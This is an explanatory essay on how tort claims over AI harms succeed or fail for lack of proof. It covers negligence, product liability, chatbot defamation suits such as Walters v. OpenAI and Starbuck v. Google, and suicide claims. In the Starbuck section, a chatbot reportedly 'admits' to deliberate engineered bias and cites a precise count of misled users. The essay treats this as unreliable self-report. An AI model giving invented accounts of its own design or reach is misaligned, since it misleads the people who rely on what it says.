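# Plausible AI Harms and Provable Damage: Why Liability Claims Fail for Want of Proof, and Whether Liability Can Deter

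## What must a claimant prove to recover damages?

Civil liability lets someone who has suffered harm make whoever caused it pay. Unlike regulation, which sets rules beforehand, it applies after the harm has happened. Claims over artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rest on tort, the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. American courts have only in the last few years begun to hear tort suits in any number about the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and English courts have heard very few. The complaints range from false accusations in a chatbot's answer to suicides after long conversations with one.

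Many of these harms are plausible but hard to prove. The evidentiary gap is the difference between a plausible harm and one that a claimant (in America, a plaintiff) has proved to the standard a court requires. How many AI claims fail because of this gap is an open question, since some claims fail for reasons unrelated to evidence and others succeed. *Damage* is the loss or injury that the law recognises as a ground for a claim, and *damages* are the money a court awards for it.

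### Negligence, one element at a time

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises a July 2026 legal statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led initiative. The taskforce sees negligence as the main route to a claim when the parties have no contract, and sees no conceptual reason why it cannot apply to AI.

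Suppose a company sells a phone app that answers questions about medicines, built on a language model licensed from a larger developer. A user, Ms Hale, asks how much of a common painkiller she can take in a day. The answer is twice the safe dose. She follows it for a week and ends up in hospital with liver failure. The company had released the app without checking its dosage answers against a pharmacist's reference.

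Ms Hale must first show that the company owed her a duty of care. She will have little trouble because her injury is physical, and everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. An analysis in Lawfare notes that only more limited duties cover reputational and emotional harm. If the answer had just frightened her, or led her to waste money on a worthless supplement, she might have lost on this point before anyone looked at the evidence.

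She must next prove breach, meaning that the company did less than a reasonable developer would have done. She need not explain what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan points to car-safety suits, where courts look at the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident rates, and he thinks similar evidence will work for AI. The missing dosage check is her best evidence, if she can get it. The company will point to whatever testing it did. After the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, OpenAI cited its pre-release testing on user mental health in its formal answer.

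Factual cause is usually harder to prove. The ordinary test is whether Ms Hale would have escaped the injury "but for" the breach. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* explains that this means imagining the defendant had acted as a reasonable person would, and asking whether the injury would still have happened. Ms Hale must therefore show that a proper check would have caught the error, that the company would then have fixed it or held the app back, and that with the right answer she would have taken a dose that spared her liver. Showing that she would be healthy if the app had never existed is not enough. Ramakrishnan discusses an argument by another law professor, Gabriel Weil, that the opacity of AI models makes the link between a skipped test and a harmful answer especially hard to establish. Ramakrishnan is less worried, because judges have relaxed such burdens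 before. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) notes, in discussing the pending suicide suits, that California words the test differently, asking juries whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

A factual cause can still be too remote for liability. If burglars notice that Ms Hale's house is empty while she is in hospital and rob it, the bad answer is a factual cause of the burglary, but no court would hold the company liable for it. Legal cause (also called proximate cause in American law) requires harm of the same general type that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Liver damage meets this test because it is the kind of harm that makes a wrong dose dangerous. Legal cause also affects whom she should sue. The UK drafters think the maker of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable, while the developer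 of a general-purpose model usually will not be, at least for uses it could not foresee.

Finally, she must prove damage, which she can do with her hospital records. If she had noticed the mistake and thrown the pills away, the company would have been just as careless but would have owed her nothing.

### What strict product liability changes

Under strict liability for defective products, Ms Hale would not have to prove breach. She would instead have to prove that the app is a product, that it was defective when the company sold or distributed it, and that the defect caused her injury. The defect can lie in manufacture, design or inadequate warnings. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes these categories from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law.

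Strict product liability eases the claimant's burden less than its name suggests. For a design defect, some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether its risks outweighed its benefits, a test Ramakrishnan regards as quite close to negligence. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, predicts that design claims will depend on evidence of a feasible alternative design. The claimant must still prove causation and damage. Product liability also applies only to products that are sold or distributed, so it does not cover a model stolen from a developer's servers or one that a company uses only internally, whereas negligence can.

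### More likely than not

A claimant must prove that each element is more likely than not, meaning that its probability is above 50%. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in American courts, the preponderance of the evidence. Suppose that Ms Hale already had a liver disease that might have caused the failure by itself, and that her losses come to $500,000. She recovers the full $500,000 if the evidence shows a 60% chance that the breach caused the failure, and nothing if it shows a 40% chance. This is the ordinary rule, but it has exceptions, such as the English doctrine of "material contribution" described in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

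It behaves oddly across a group. Take 100 users with the same history and the same loss, each with a 40% chance that the app was to blame. On average the app injured 40 of them and did $20 million of damage, and the company pays none of it. At 60% the damage is $30 million and the company pays $50 million. (Where a court gets such a percentage at all, it usually comes from epidemiology.)

Long causal chains make a claim harder to prove. If three independent links are each 75% likely, all three together are only about 42% likely (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so the claimant's whole account is probably wrong even though each link is probably right. Jurors do not normally multiply probabilities this way, and claimants may win more often than the calculation suggests.

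In suits over drugs and chemicals, lawyers divide factual cause into two questions. General causation is whether a product can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this claimant's injury. For Ms Hale, general causation is easy to prove because doctors know what an overdose of that painkiller does to a liver, but specific causation is disputed because of her earlier disease. If her injury were instead a depression that deepened over six months of talking to a companion chatbot, both questions would be open. The Arnold & Porter lawyers compare such cases with tobacco and pharmaceutical litigation, where evidence of a risk does not establish causation. They expect defendants to point to earlier illness, outside stress and the user's own conduct.

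### Ways to lose

News reports of a failed claim often put it down to a lack of "harm", which can mean quite different things.

The law does not compensate some kinds of real harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that, through its developer's carelessness, engages a child in sexualised conversation and leaves the child severely distressed. Under existing negligence doctrine, the child cannot recover because the duty to avoid purely emotional injury is so narrow. A customer whom an AI sales agent cheats out of money cannot recover either. Better evidence would not help either claimant. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings on a similar ground. According to Arnold & Porter, the court held that state law requires physical injury for a product liability claim.

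A claimant with a recognised injury may instead fail to tie it to the breach, as Ms Hale does at 40%. Or she may prove the cause but not the amount of her loss. If she had just started a design business, she could prove her hospital bills with invoices, but any figure for next year's lost profits would be close to guesswork. Courts are generally less strict about proof of amount than proof of cause. They accept a reasonable estimate but not speculation, so a claimant who can't prove the full amount often recovers part of her loss rather than nothing. The evidentiary gap includes missing proof of cause or amount, but not the absence of any duty.

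Claimants can recover damages for some wrongs without proving loss. A court can award a nominal sum for trespass or battery because the defendant invaded a right. Courts traditionally presumed damages for libel, on the assumption that a defamatory publication does some harm, though American constitutional law and English statute now restrict this. In the United States, the owner of a copyright registered in time can choose statutory damages, ordinarily $750 to $30,000 for each work, instead of proving the loss the infringement caused.

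RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* lists punitive damages and injunctions (orders to do something or stop doing it) as remedies alongside compensation. Punitive damages exist to punish and deter, and American courts reserve them for outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to other people's rights. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would expose itself to them if it defended the release of a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the risk.

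### From complaint to judgment

Courts test these elements at different stages of a lawsuit, and much more strictly at some stages than at others. After the claimant files a complaint, an American defendant usually makes a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California's state courts), arguing that the claim would fail even if its factual allegations were true. The judge assumes that they are true and hears no witnesses, so a claimant who survives the motion has not yet proved anything about what happened, and one who loses may only have alleged too few facts. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports a dismissal of this type in June 2026, granted because xAI, a rival developer, had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

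In discovery, which the English call disclosure, each side must hand over relevant documents. Ms Hale would probably first see the company's testing records at this stage. The judge then decides which expert witnesses may testify. Arnold & Porter expects chatbot cases to depend more on that decision, and on proof about the individual user, than on early motions. Next, the judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without trial, if the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. The law firm Quinn Emanuel recounts that OpenAI won summary judgment in Georgia in May 2025, in a suit over false statements by ChatGPT. Any claims that survive go to trial. American jurors commonly return a general verdict, a single answer that combines breach and causation, so even a win may not reveal how sure they were about the cause.

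Most cases settle before a court decides whether the claimant has proved the claim. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her teenage son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. In January 2026 the companies were reported to have agreed to settle it and four related suits, and no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the death.

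Decided cases probably include a disproportionate number of failed claims, because companies have good reason to settle when they face damaging chat logs and a grieving family, and to fight weak claims to judgment. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings create a bias in the other direction by turning away claims that they believe but cannot prove, so those claims never appear in the reports. A settlement also does not prove causation. If both sides give Ms Hale a 30% chance of winning $500,000, her claim is worth about $150,000 before costs, even though she would probably lose at trial.

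### Bars that have nothing to do with proof

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a typical use in September 2026. A California judge held that the statute barred a proposed class action against Google, regardless of how much anyone had lost. The suit accused Google of advertising its app store as safe while the store carried cryptocurrency scams. The claimants may amend their complaint and try again.

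It is doubtful whether Section 230 covers sentences that a chatbot composes. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that it cannot, because the company is then the creator of the content, but concedes that companies may describe the output as a remix of their training data. Claimants also try to avoid the statute by suing over a service's design, and in March 2026 two juries found for them in social media cases (Bloomberg Government, *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, 2026). In August 2026 a federal appeals court held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Judge Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 immunity at the dismissal stage. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services must now fight long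 and costly suits before they can get rid of them. Delaying these appeals should also let more claims reach discovery, where evidence of causation comes to light.

The First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, is a separate defence. The judge in Garcia's case found that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that it barred the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). The defence has come up again in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, brought by a woman who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI also argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU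 Shooter's Crimes*. A judge could accept both of these arguments and still believe the widow's whole account.

Strict liability also raises a dispute over whether software is a "product" or a "service". Ramakrishnan finds that no American state court has clearly resolved the question. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated certain design features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. Ramakrishnan writes that the judge in Garcia's case held the chatbot to be a product, while Arnold & Porter writes that the question remained open. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the judge accepted the product label when she let the claims go forward, but the case settled before any final ruling.

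In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods. The UK drafters think pure software is unlikely to count as goods, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act. If Ms Hale lived in England and had used only a phone app, she would have to rely on negligence or on her contract with the company. If a pill-dispensing machine running the same model had given her the same overdose, she could have sued without proving that anyone was careless.

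## Why is it hard to prove reputational damage from a chatbot's false statement?

Ms Hale could prove her injury with hospital records. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls an embezzler has no equivalent records, because the damage to his reputation is that other people think less of him, and they rarely put that in writing. Defamation is the tort that covers this harm, and it includes libel (mostly written statements) and slander (mostly spoken ones).

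The claimant has to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about him to at least one other person, was at fault to some degree, and caused him harm. Lawyers call the communication "publication", even if only one person reads it. Jurisdictions differ on whether that reader must also have believed the statement. In Delaware it is enough that a reader would understand it as defamatory, according to a judge's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). But a statement that nobody believes does little damage anywhere, so in practice a claimant usually needs to show that someone believed it.

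### One reader instead of thousands

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a named accountant stole from a client. Readers take a news story as a statement of fact. American courts presume that somebody reads an article in a circulating periodical, so the accountant does not have to find a reader. To prove fault, he can question the reporter and the editor and compare what they did with the checks that journalists normally make. Because the paper sells in the town where his clients live, a jury can infer harm.

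Now suppose a chatbot makes the same accusation to one user. The user has probably seen warnings that answers may be wrong, and the company will argue that nobody could take the answers for statements of fact. The accountant may never learn who the user was, because only the user and the company have a record of the conversation. If he finds the accusation by typing in his own name, he has not shown publication, which requires that the statement reach someone other than him. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* about credit files that never left the company. His screenshot also does not show what anyone else read, because the model generates each answer anew and the next user may get a different one.

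Fault is also harder to prove, because nobody at the company wrote the sentence or saw it before the user did. The accountant must look for carelessness in how the company built the system or in what it did after he complained. He also loses nothing if the only reader believes the statement but lives a thousand miles away and will never need an accountant.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host who calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes his suit as the first of its kind against an AI developer. It arose from a ChatGPT conversation on 3 May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's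 attorney general. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read the document. He tried the link twice more and eventually got a summary of a complaint that did not exist.

In the invented case, the foundation's founder was suing Walters, supposedly its former treasurer and chief financial officer, for fraud and embezzlement. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) lists the false allegations that he had spent the foundation's money on himself, manipulated bank statements to hide it, and failed to give the leadership accurate accounts. ChatGPT also produced a full text of the complaint. Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of any of this.

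Riehl had good reasons to doubt the accusation. He already had the real complaint and a press release about it, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. When he asked ChatGPT for news coverage, he got the reply that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the suit began. Within about ninety minutes he had established that the accusation was false. ABA Journal reports that he did not repeat it in print.

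The case proceeded to the evidence after the court refused to dismiss it in January 2024. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds.

The judge's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters. She relied on OpenAI's general disclaimers, the warnings within the conversation, and Riehl's own disbelief. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* points out that the reasonable-reader standard allows "time for reflection", which helps a defendant whose reader later checked the output. Yaron Dori, a technology lawyer, adds that the judge cited expert testimony that attributed part of the error to Riehl's prompting and his decision to ignore the warnings.

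Walters had argued that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who tells a story while admitting it may be untrue, and that a defendant should not escape libel law by adding a few disclaimers. The ruling only partly answers this argument, because Riehl had far more reason for doubt than most users do. Someone who asks a one-line question about a stranger and gets a fluent accusation, with no earlier refusal and no press release to check it against, has only the general disclaimer as a warning. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if such disclaimers are enough by themselves, this whole category of litigation is moot.

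The second ground was fault. An ordinary claimant in Georgia must show at least negligence, which for a publisher means falling short of the skill and care normal in its profession. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce false output, and Walters called no one to rebut him. Walters mainly argued that OpenAI had been careless in releasing ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce falsehoods. Judge Cason rejected this argument as a form of strict liability, because it would make a developer liable for every mistake its language model made, however careful the developer had been.

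She also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, with a radio audience of 1.2 million for each quarter of an hour. American public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with spite. They must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities. Walters argued that OpenAI's constant disclaimers proved it knew it was spreading falsehoods, and he quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. The judge required awareness that this particular answer to Riehl would probably be false, which nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing. General knowledge that the system makes mistakes was not enough.

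That reasoning makes actual malice almost impossible to prove for a chatbot's first false answer. Malice is easier to prove if the claimant warns the company and the chatbot then repeats the accusation.

The third ground was damage. Walters admitted in his deposition (sworn testimony before trial) that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual loss. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had failed to prove actual malice. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires before a defamation claimant can recover punitive damages, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* explains. That left presumed damages, and the judge held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption.

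Any one of these grounds would have ended the case. Judge Cason wrote that the first "alone is sufficient", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). Even if Walters had shown that sponsors cancelled deals with him, he would still have lost on meaning and on fault. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI claims fail because claimants cannot prove damage. Walters did lack evidence on fault, where a rival expert might have helped him. But there seems to have been no damage to prove, since the only known reader did not believe the story and did not pass it on.

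### When courts presume the damage

Walters relied on presumed damages because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime. Many American states treat a false accusation of crime, or of dishonesty in someone's work, as defamation *per se* (in itself), so the claimant need not prove a specific loss. The reasoning is that these statements nearly always do harm and that the harm can almost never be proved. For example, a client who hears that an accountant steals will usually go elsewhere without saying why.

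The US Supreme Court limited this practice in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). A magazine had called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a Leninist and accused him of helping to frame a policeman. Because Gertz was not a public figure, the Court allowed him to recover by proving some fault rather than actual malice, but only for "actual injury". The justices worried that juries allowed to award damages without evidence of loss would use them to punish unpopular opinions. They defined actual injury broadly, to include humiliation, mental anguish and lost standing in the community as well as lost money. Under *Gertz*, a claimant who can't prove actual malice therefore needs evidence of harm, though not necessarily of financial loss.

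The limit applies to matters of public concern. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting agency had wrongly told five subscribers, in a confidential report, that a building contractor was bankrupt. The Court treated this as a private matter and upheld an award of $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without a finding of actual malice. A chatbot's audience is much closer to those five subscribers than to a magazine's readership. A private person whom a chatbot accuses of stealing from her employer might therefore do better than Walters, whose case the judge considered a matter of public concern because it involved an advocacy group's funds. She would still have to prove publication and fault, and a jury may well presume very little damage from one reader. Courts in some states, such as Tennessee, do not presume damages in any defamation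 case.

In England, under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless its publication "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. A business must show actual or likely serious financial loss. The Supreme Court interpreted the section in *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd* (2019), a case about newspaper articles that repeated allegations of domestic abuse and child abduction against Bruno Lachaux. Lachaux argued that it was enough for the words to be seriously damaging by their nature. The Court agreed with the newspapers that he had to prove the articles' actual effect on his reputation. He still won, because a judge could infer serious harm from the gravity of the allegations, the size of the readership, and the likelihood that some readers knew him or would come to know him.

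Two of those three supports are missing when a chatbot answers one stranger. The claimant could still succeed if that one reader was important enough, such as an employer about to hire him or a bank deciding on a loan. He would need that reader as a witness.

### Customers who gave a reason

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, says it has such witnesses. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had backed out after Google searches returned the claim that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued Wolf River. The company sued Google for defamation on 11 March 2025, blaming the AI-generated answers in Google's search results.

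This is most of the evidence that Walters lacked. Several people outside the company read the statement, believed it, and cancelled contracts, each of which has a price. Wolf River must still prove fault. A contractor is probably not a public figure, so negligence may be enough, but an allegation that the state had pursued a company for cheating its customers is very likely a matter of public concern. If so, under *Gertz* Wolf River could not rely on presumed damages unless it also proved actual malice. Without that proof, it would need the cancelled contracts to show actual damage.

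Google can challenge the evidence for each customer. People cancel solar installations because interest rates rise or a neighbour complains about his own panels, and a buyer who wants to get out of a contract may give the most convenient excuse. What a customer told a salesman is also weaker evidence than her sworn testimony. The amount is even harder to prove. In 2025 Wolf River claimed at least $110 million, which presumably includes sales lost to people who searched, read the answer and never telephoned. Nobody knows who these people are, so they can't testify. An expert would have to estimate their number, perhaps by comparing sales before and after the false answers appeared. Wolf River could therefore prove its case on the named contracts and still recover only a fraction of its claim. No court appears to have ruled on the merits yet.

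### Starbuck and the chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has sued two companies. He sued Meta first, in April 2025, after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The parties settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether he had suffered any damage.

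Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His *Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says the suit is about Bard, Google's first chatbot, but the 22 statements he is suing over date from August to October 2025, after Google had merged Bard into its successor, Gemini. They include accusations of rape and claims that he had been convicted of assault and had admitted shooting a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of the statements is true.

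On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, rejecting for now Google's arguments on publication, actual malice and damage. At this stage Delaware requires a claimant to show only that success is conceivable, a lower standard than the federal courts' requirement that it be plausible.

To show publication to third parties, Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements, that a woman had asked him in 2025 whether the assault allegations were true, and that another person believed he had been at the Capitol. He did not name the woman or the other person. He also relied on a supposed admission by the chatbot that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to disbelieve everything its AI said about him except this admission. Adams replied that she could not assume the AI's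 statements were never true. She considered it at least possible that the system tracked its users, that it had counted correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into producing the number.

She treated actual malice similarly. Starbuck alleged that the chatbot had generated text admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whom Google's executives disliked politically. The judge called the theory sensational, but before discovery she would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and report on it accurately.

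A chatbot's statements about how many people it has misled are poor evidence. A language model answers questions about itself by the same process that produces its other answers, and it ordinarily has no access to its maker's usage records. Giving the number to seven digits doesn't make it more reliable, and a user who keeps asking for a number is quite likely to get one eventually. Adams did not find that the figure was right, and she acknowledged that it could be challenging later to prove who received the statements about Starbuck. The allegation got Starbuck past the motion, and Google's records should now show roughly how many people asked about him and what they read.

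Starbuck has a better argument on fault, because he complained. He posted about Bard's statements in December 2023, tagging Google and its chief executive, and an employee wrote to him the same day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Judge Cason had found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the answer to Riehl, whereas Starbuck can say that Google had notice. The letters' contents are not yet in evidence, however. He must eventually prove that the particular people responsible for the output acted with actual malice, and it's unclear who those people are when a large team builds and runs the system.

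The parties disagreed about which state's law applied to damage. Delaware recognises defamation *per se*, while Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of harm but accepts emotional distress. Starbuck had said he feared that someone would attack him or his family because of the accusations, and had mentioned death threats that the FBI was investigating. The judge found this sufficient under either state's law and did not decide which applied. Starbuck did not need to allege that he had lost work or friends. At trial he would have to show that Google's statements caused his distress, which could be difficult because he is a political activist and has other reasons to receive threats.

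Discovery will also have to establish which disclaimers users saw, what prompts produced the confessions, and who the two strangers are. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that Google would want to question the strangers, and said "that's probably our problem at that stage". Whether AI output can be defamatory at all also remains open, since Google assumed it could be, but only for the purposes of the motion.

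### An order to stop

Two German publishers avoided most of these difficulties by not asking for money. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam". Those searches produced an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google shows with its search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The summaries linked the publisher and a subsidiary to unrelated companies with bad reputations. They also accused the publisher of trapping customers in subscriptions and billing people based on phone calls that never happened. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

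On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts had previously treated search engines as intermediaries, responsible only once someone had alerted them to an obvious violation. The judges held that an AI Overview was Google's own statement. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the judges reasoned that the summaries used their own words and contained claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them like links would have left the victims with nobody to sue. The judges also considered whether a duty to check the content might arise only after a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained.

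Google argued, as OpenAI had in Georgia, that users know not to trust AI blindly. The Munich Regional Court I answered that the summary made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. The facts of the two cases differed, since Riehl had received warnings in the same conversation, while the German searcher got a confident "Yes".

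The publishers needed little evidence. One sworn statement that they had no connection with the disreputable companies was enough, because Google offered nothing substantial against it. Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were insufficient. Fault was irrelevant, and the publishers did not have to identify a lost customer, since accusations of fraud against a bookseller's core business were plainly capable of harming it.

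A claimant who wants money must prove a past loss, its cause and its rough size, but one who wants an order to stop only has to show that the statement is unlawful and that the defendant may repeat it. Google pointed out that its overview had already changed. The court still found a risk of repetition, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the text again. The variability of the output, which makes it hard to prove what a past user read, helped the publishers here.

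The proceedings were also provisional. In an ordinary German trial, the claimant must convince the judge of a fact, but for a preliminary injunction the claimant only has to make it credible, and can do so with a sworn statement. To get compensation, the publishers would have to prove fault and loss at the higher standard.

The publishers lost on one point even under the lower standard of proof. The overview had said that they worked with a particular debt-collection firm. The court did not think this claim damaging enough to make Google show that it was true, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it.

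Google must pay 80% of the court costs. It described the errors as "specific and narrow" and said in June 2026 that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Richard Connor of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle noted at the time that the ruling was not yet final.

Claimants elsewhere could not simply copy the publishers. In England the serious-harm test is part of the definition of a defamatory statement, so it applies even to a claimant who wants only an injunction. Because of the First Amendment, American judges are very reluctant to forbid speech before a trial has established that it is false and unlawful. An order of this kind is also harder to enforce against a chatbot than against a search summary, because the publishers can check a summary by searching for their own name but cannot check what a chatbot told somebody else in private.

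## How do courts decide whether a chatbot caused a psychological injury?

Someone whose depression deepened over months of talking to a chatbot often has the whole conversation, as may her family after her death, whereas a person whom a chatbot libels usually cannot see the conversation that harmed him. But it is hard to prove that the conversation contributed to her harm. Mental illness usually has several causes, many of which predate the use of the chatbot, and no blood test can separate their effects.

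### When the law compensates mental injury

If Ms Hale's overdose had also left her anxious and sleepless, she could claim for the anxiety along with the liver damage. Without a physical injury, she would need an exception to the rule that people owe no general duty to avoid causing distress. American courts commonly make an exception for someone the defendant's carelessness put in immediate physical danger, and most also allow claims by close relatives who saw the accident.

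Another exception covers relationships where carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a man sue a hospital that had wrongly diagnosed his wife with syphilis and told her to inform him, after which the marriage broke down. A company that markets a chatbot for emotional support could face a similar argument, but later decisions narrowed *Molien*, and the argument is largely untested.

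English law treats a recognised psychiatric illness as personal injury, but grief and distress alone are not enough for a negligence claim. Someone who becomes ill because of another person's injury or death must also meet strict conditions, including having been present at the accident or its immediate aftermath. A parent who falls ill after learning of a child's suicide would therefore struggle to recover damages for that illness.

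Claims over self-harm and suicide avoid this obstacle because the injuries are physical, which probably helps explain why so many chatbot suits concern deaths. But these claims face a different obstacle.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so they did not consider someone else's carelessness the legal cause of the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision killed himself eight months later. His family said his injuries had driven him insane, but the US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable, because the suicide was a new cause that nobody would naturally have expected from a collision.

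Later courts made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant can be liable for a suicide if he caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. If the person understood the act and could have resisted, the carelessness is not treated as the legal cause of the death. Causation is easier to prove when the defendant meant to cause serious distress, because the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide.

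The House of Lords went further in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). Thomas Corr, a factory worker, became severely depressed after a machine nearly killed him, and he took his own life six years later. His employer had to compensate his widow. The judges accepted that he knew what he was doing but did not regard his suicide as fully voluntary, because depression had impaired his judgment.

A further exception applies to defendants whose job includes preventing suicide, such as jailers and psychiatric hospitals. The suicide does not excuse them, because it is the very event they had a duty to guard against. California's Supreme Court has kept this group small. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), it held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist.

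*Nally* is a difficult precedent for families who sue over chatbots, because a chatbot resembles a pastor more than a hospital with locked doors. Their best answer is that the pastors failed to rescue someone from a danger they did not create, whereas the families accuse OpenAI of creating or increasing the danger. *Tate* poses a separate difficulty. Messages in which a user calmly plans his death over several weeks are distressing evidence against the company, but its lawyers can also cite them to show that he controlled his actions.

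### What makes a factor "substantial"

California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be "more than a remote or trivial factor", but it need not be the only cause. This wording suits claims about mental illness because jurors can find that a product contributed to the claimant's illness even if they accept that her childhood did too.

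In most cases, the instruction on the "substantial factor" test adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. This brings back the "but for" test, so the claimant must then show that she would have been less ill, or would have recovered sooner, if the company had behaved properly.

If the plaintiff was already ill, the defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that a sturdier person would have been unharmed, but it pays only for the worsening of her illness. A jury may therefore have to estimate how depressed she would have been without the chatbot, which no witness can observe.

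### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

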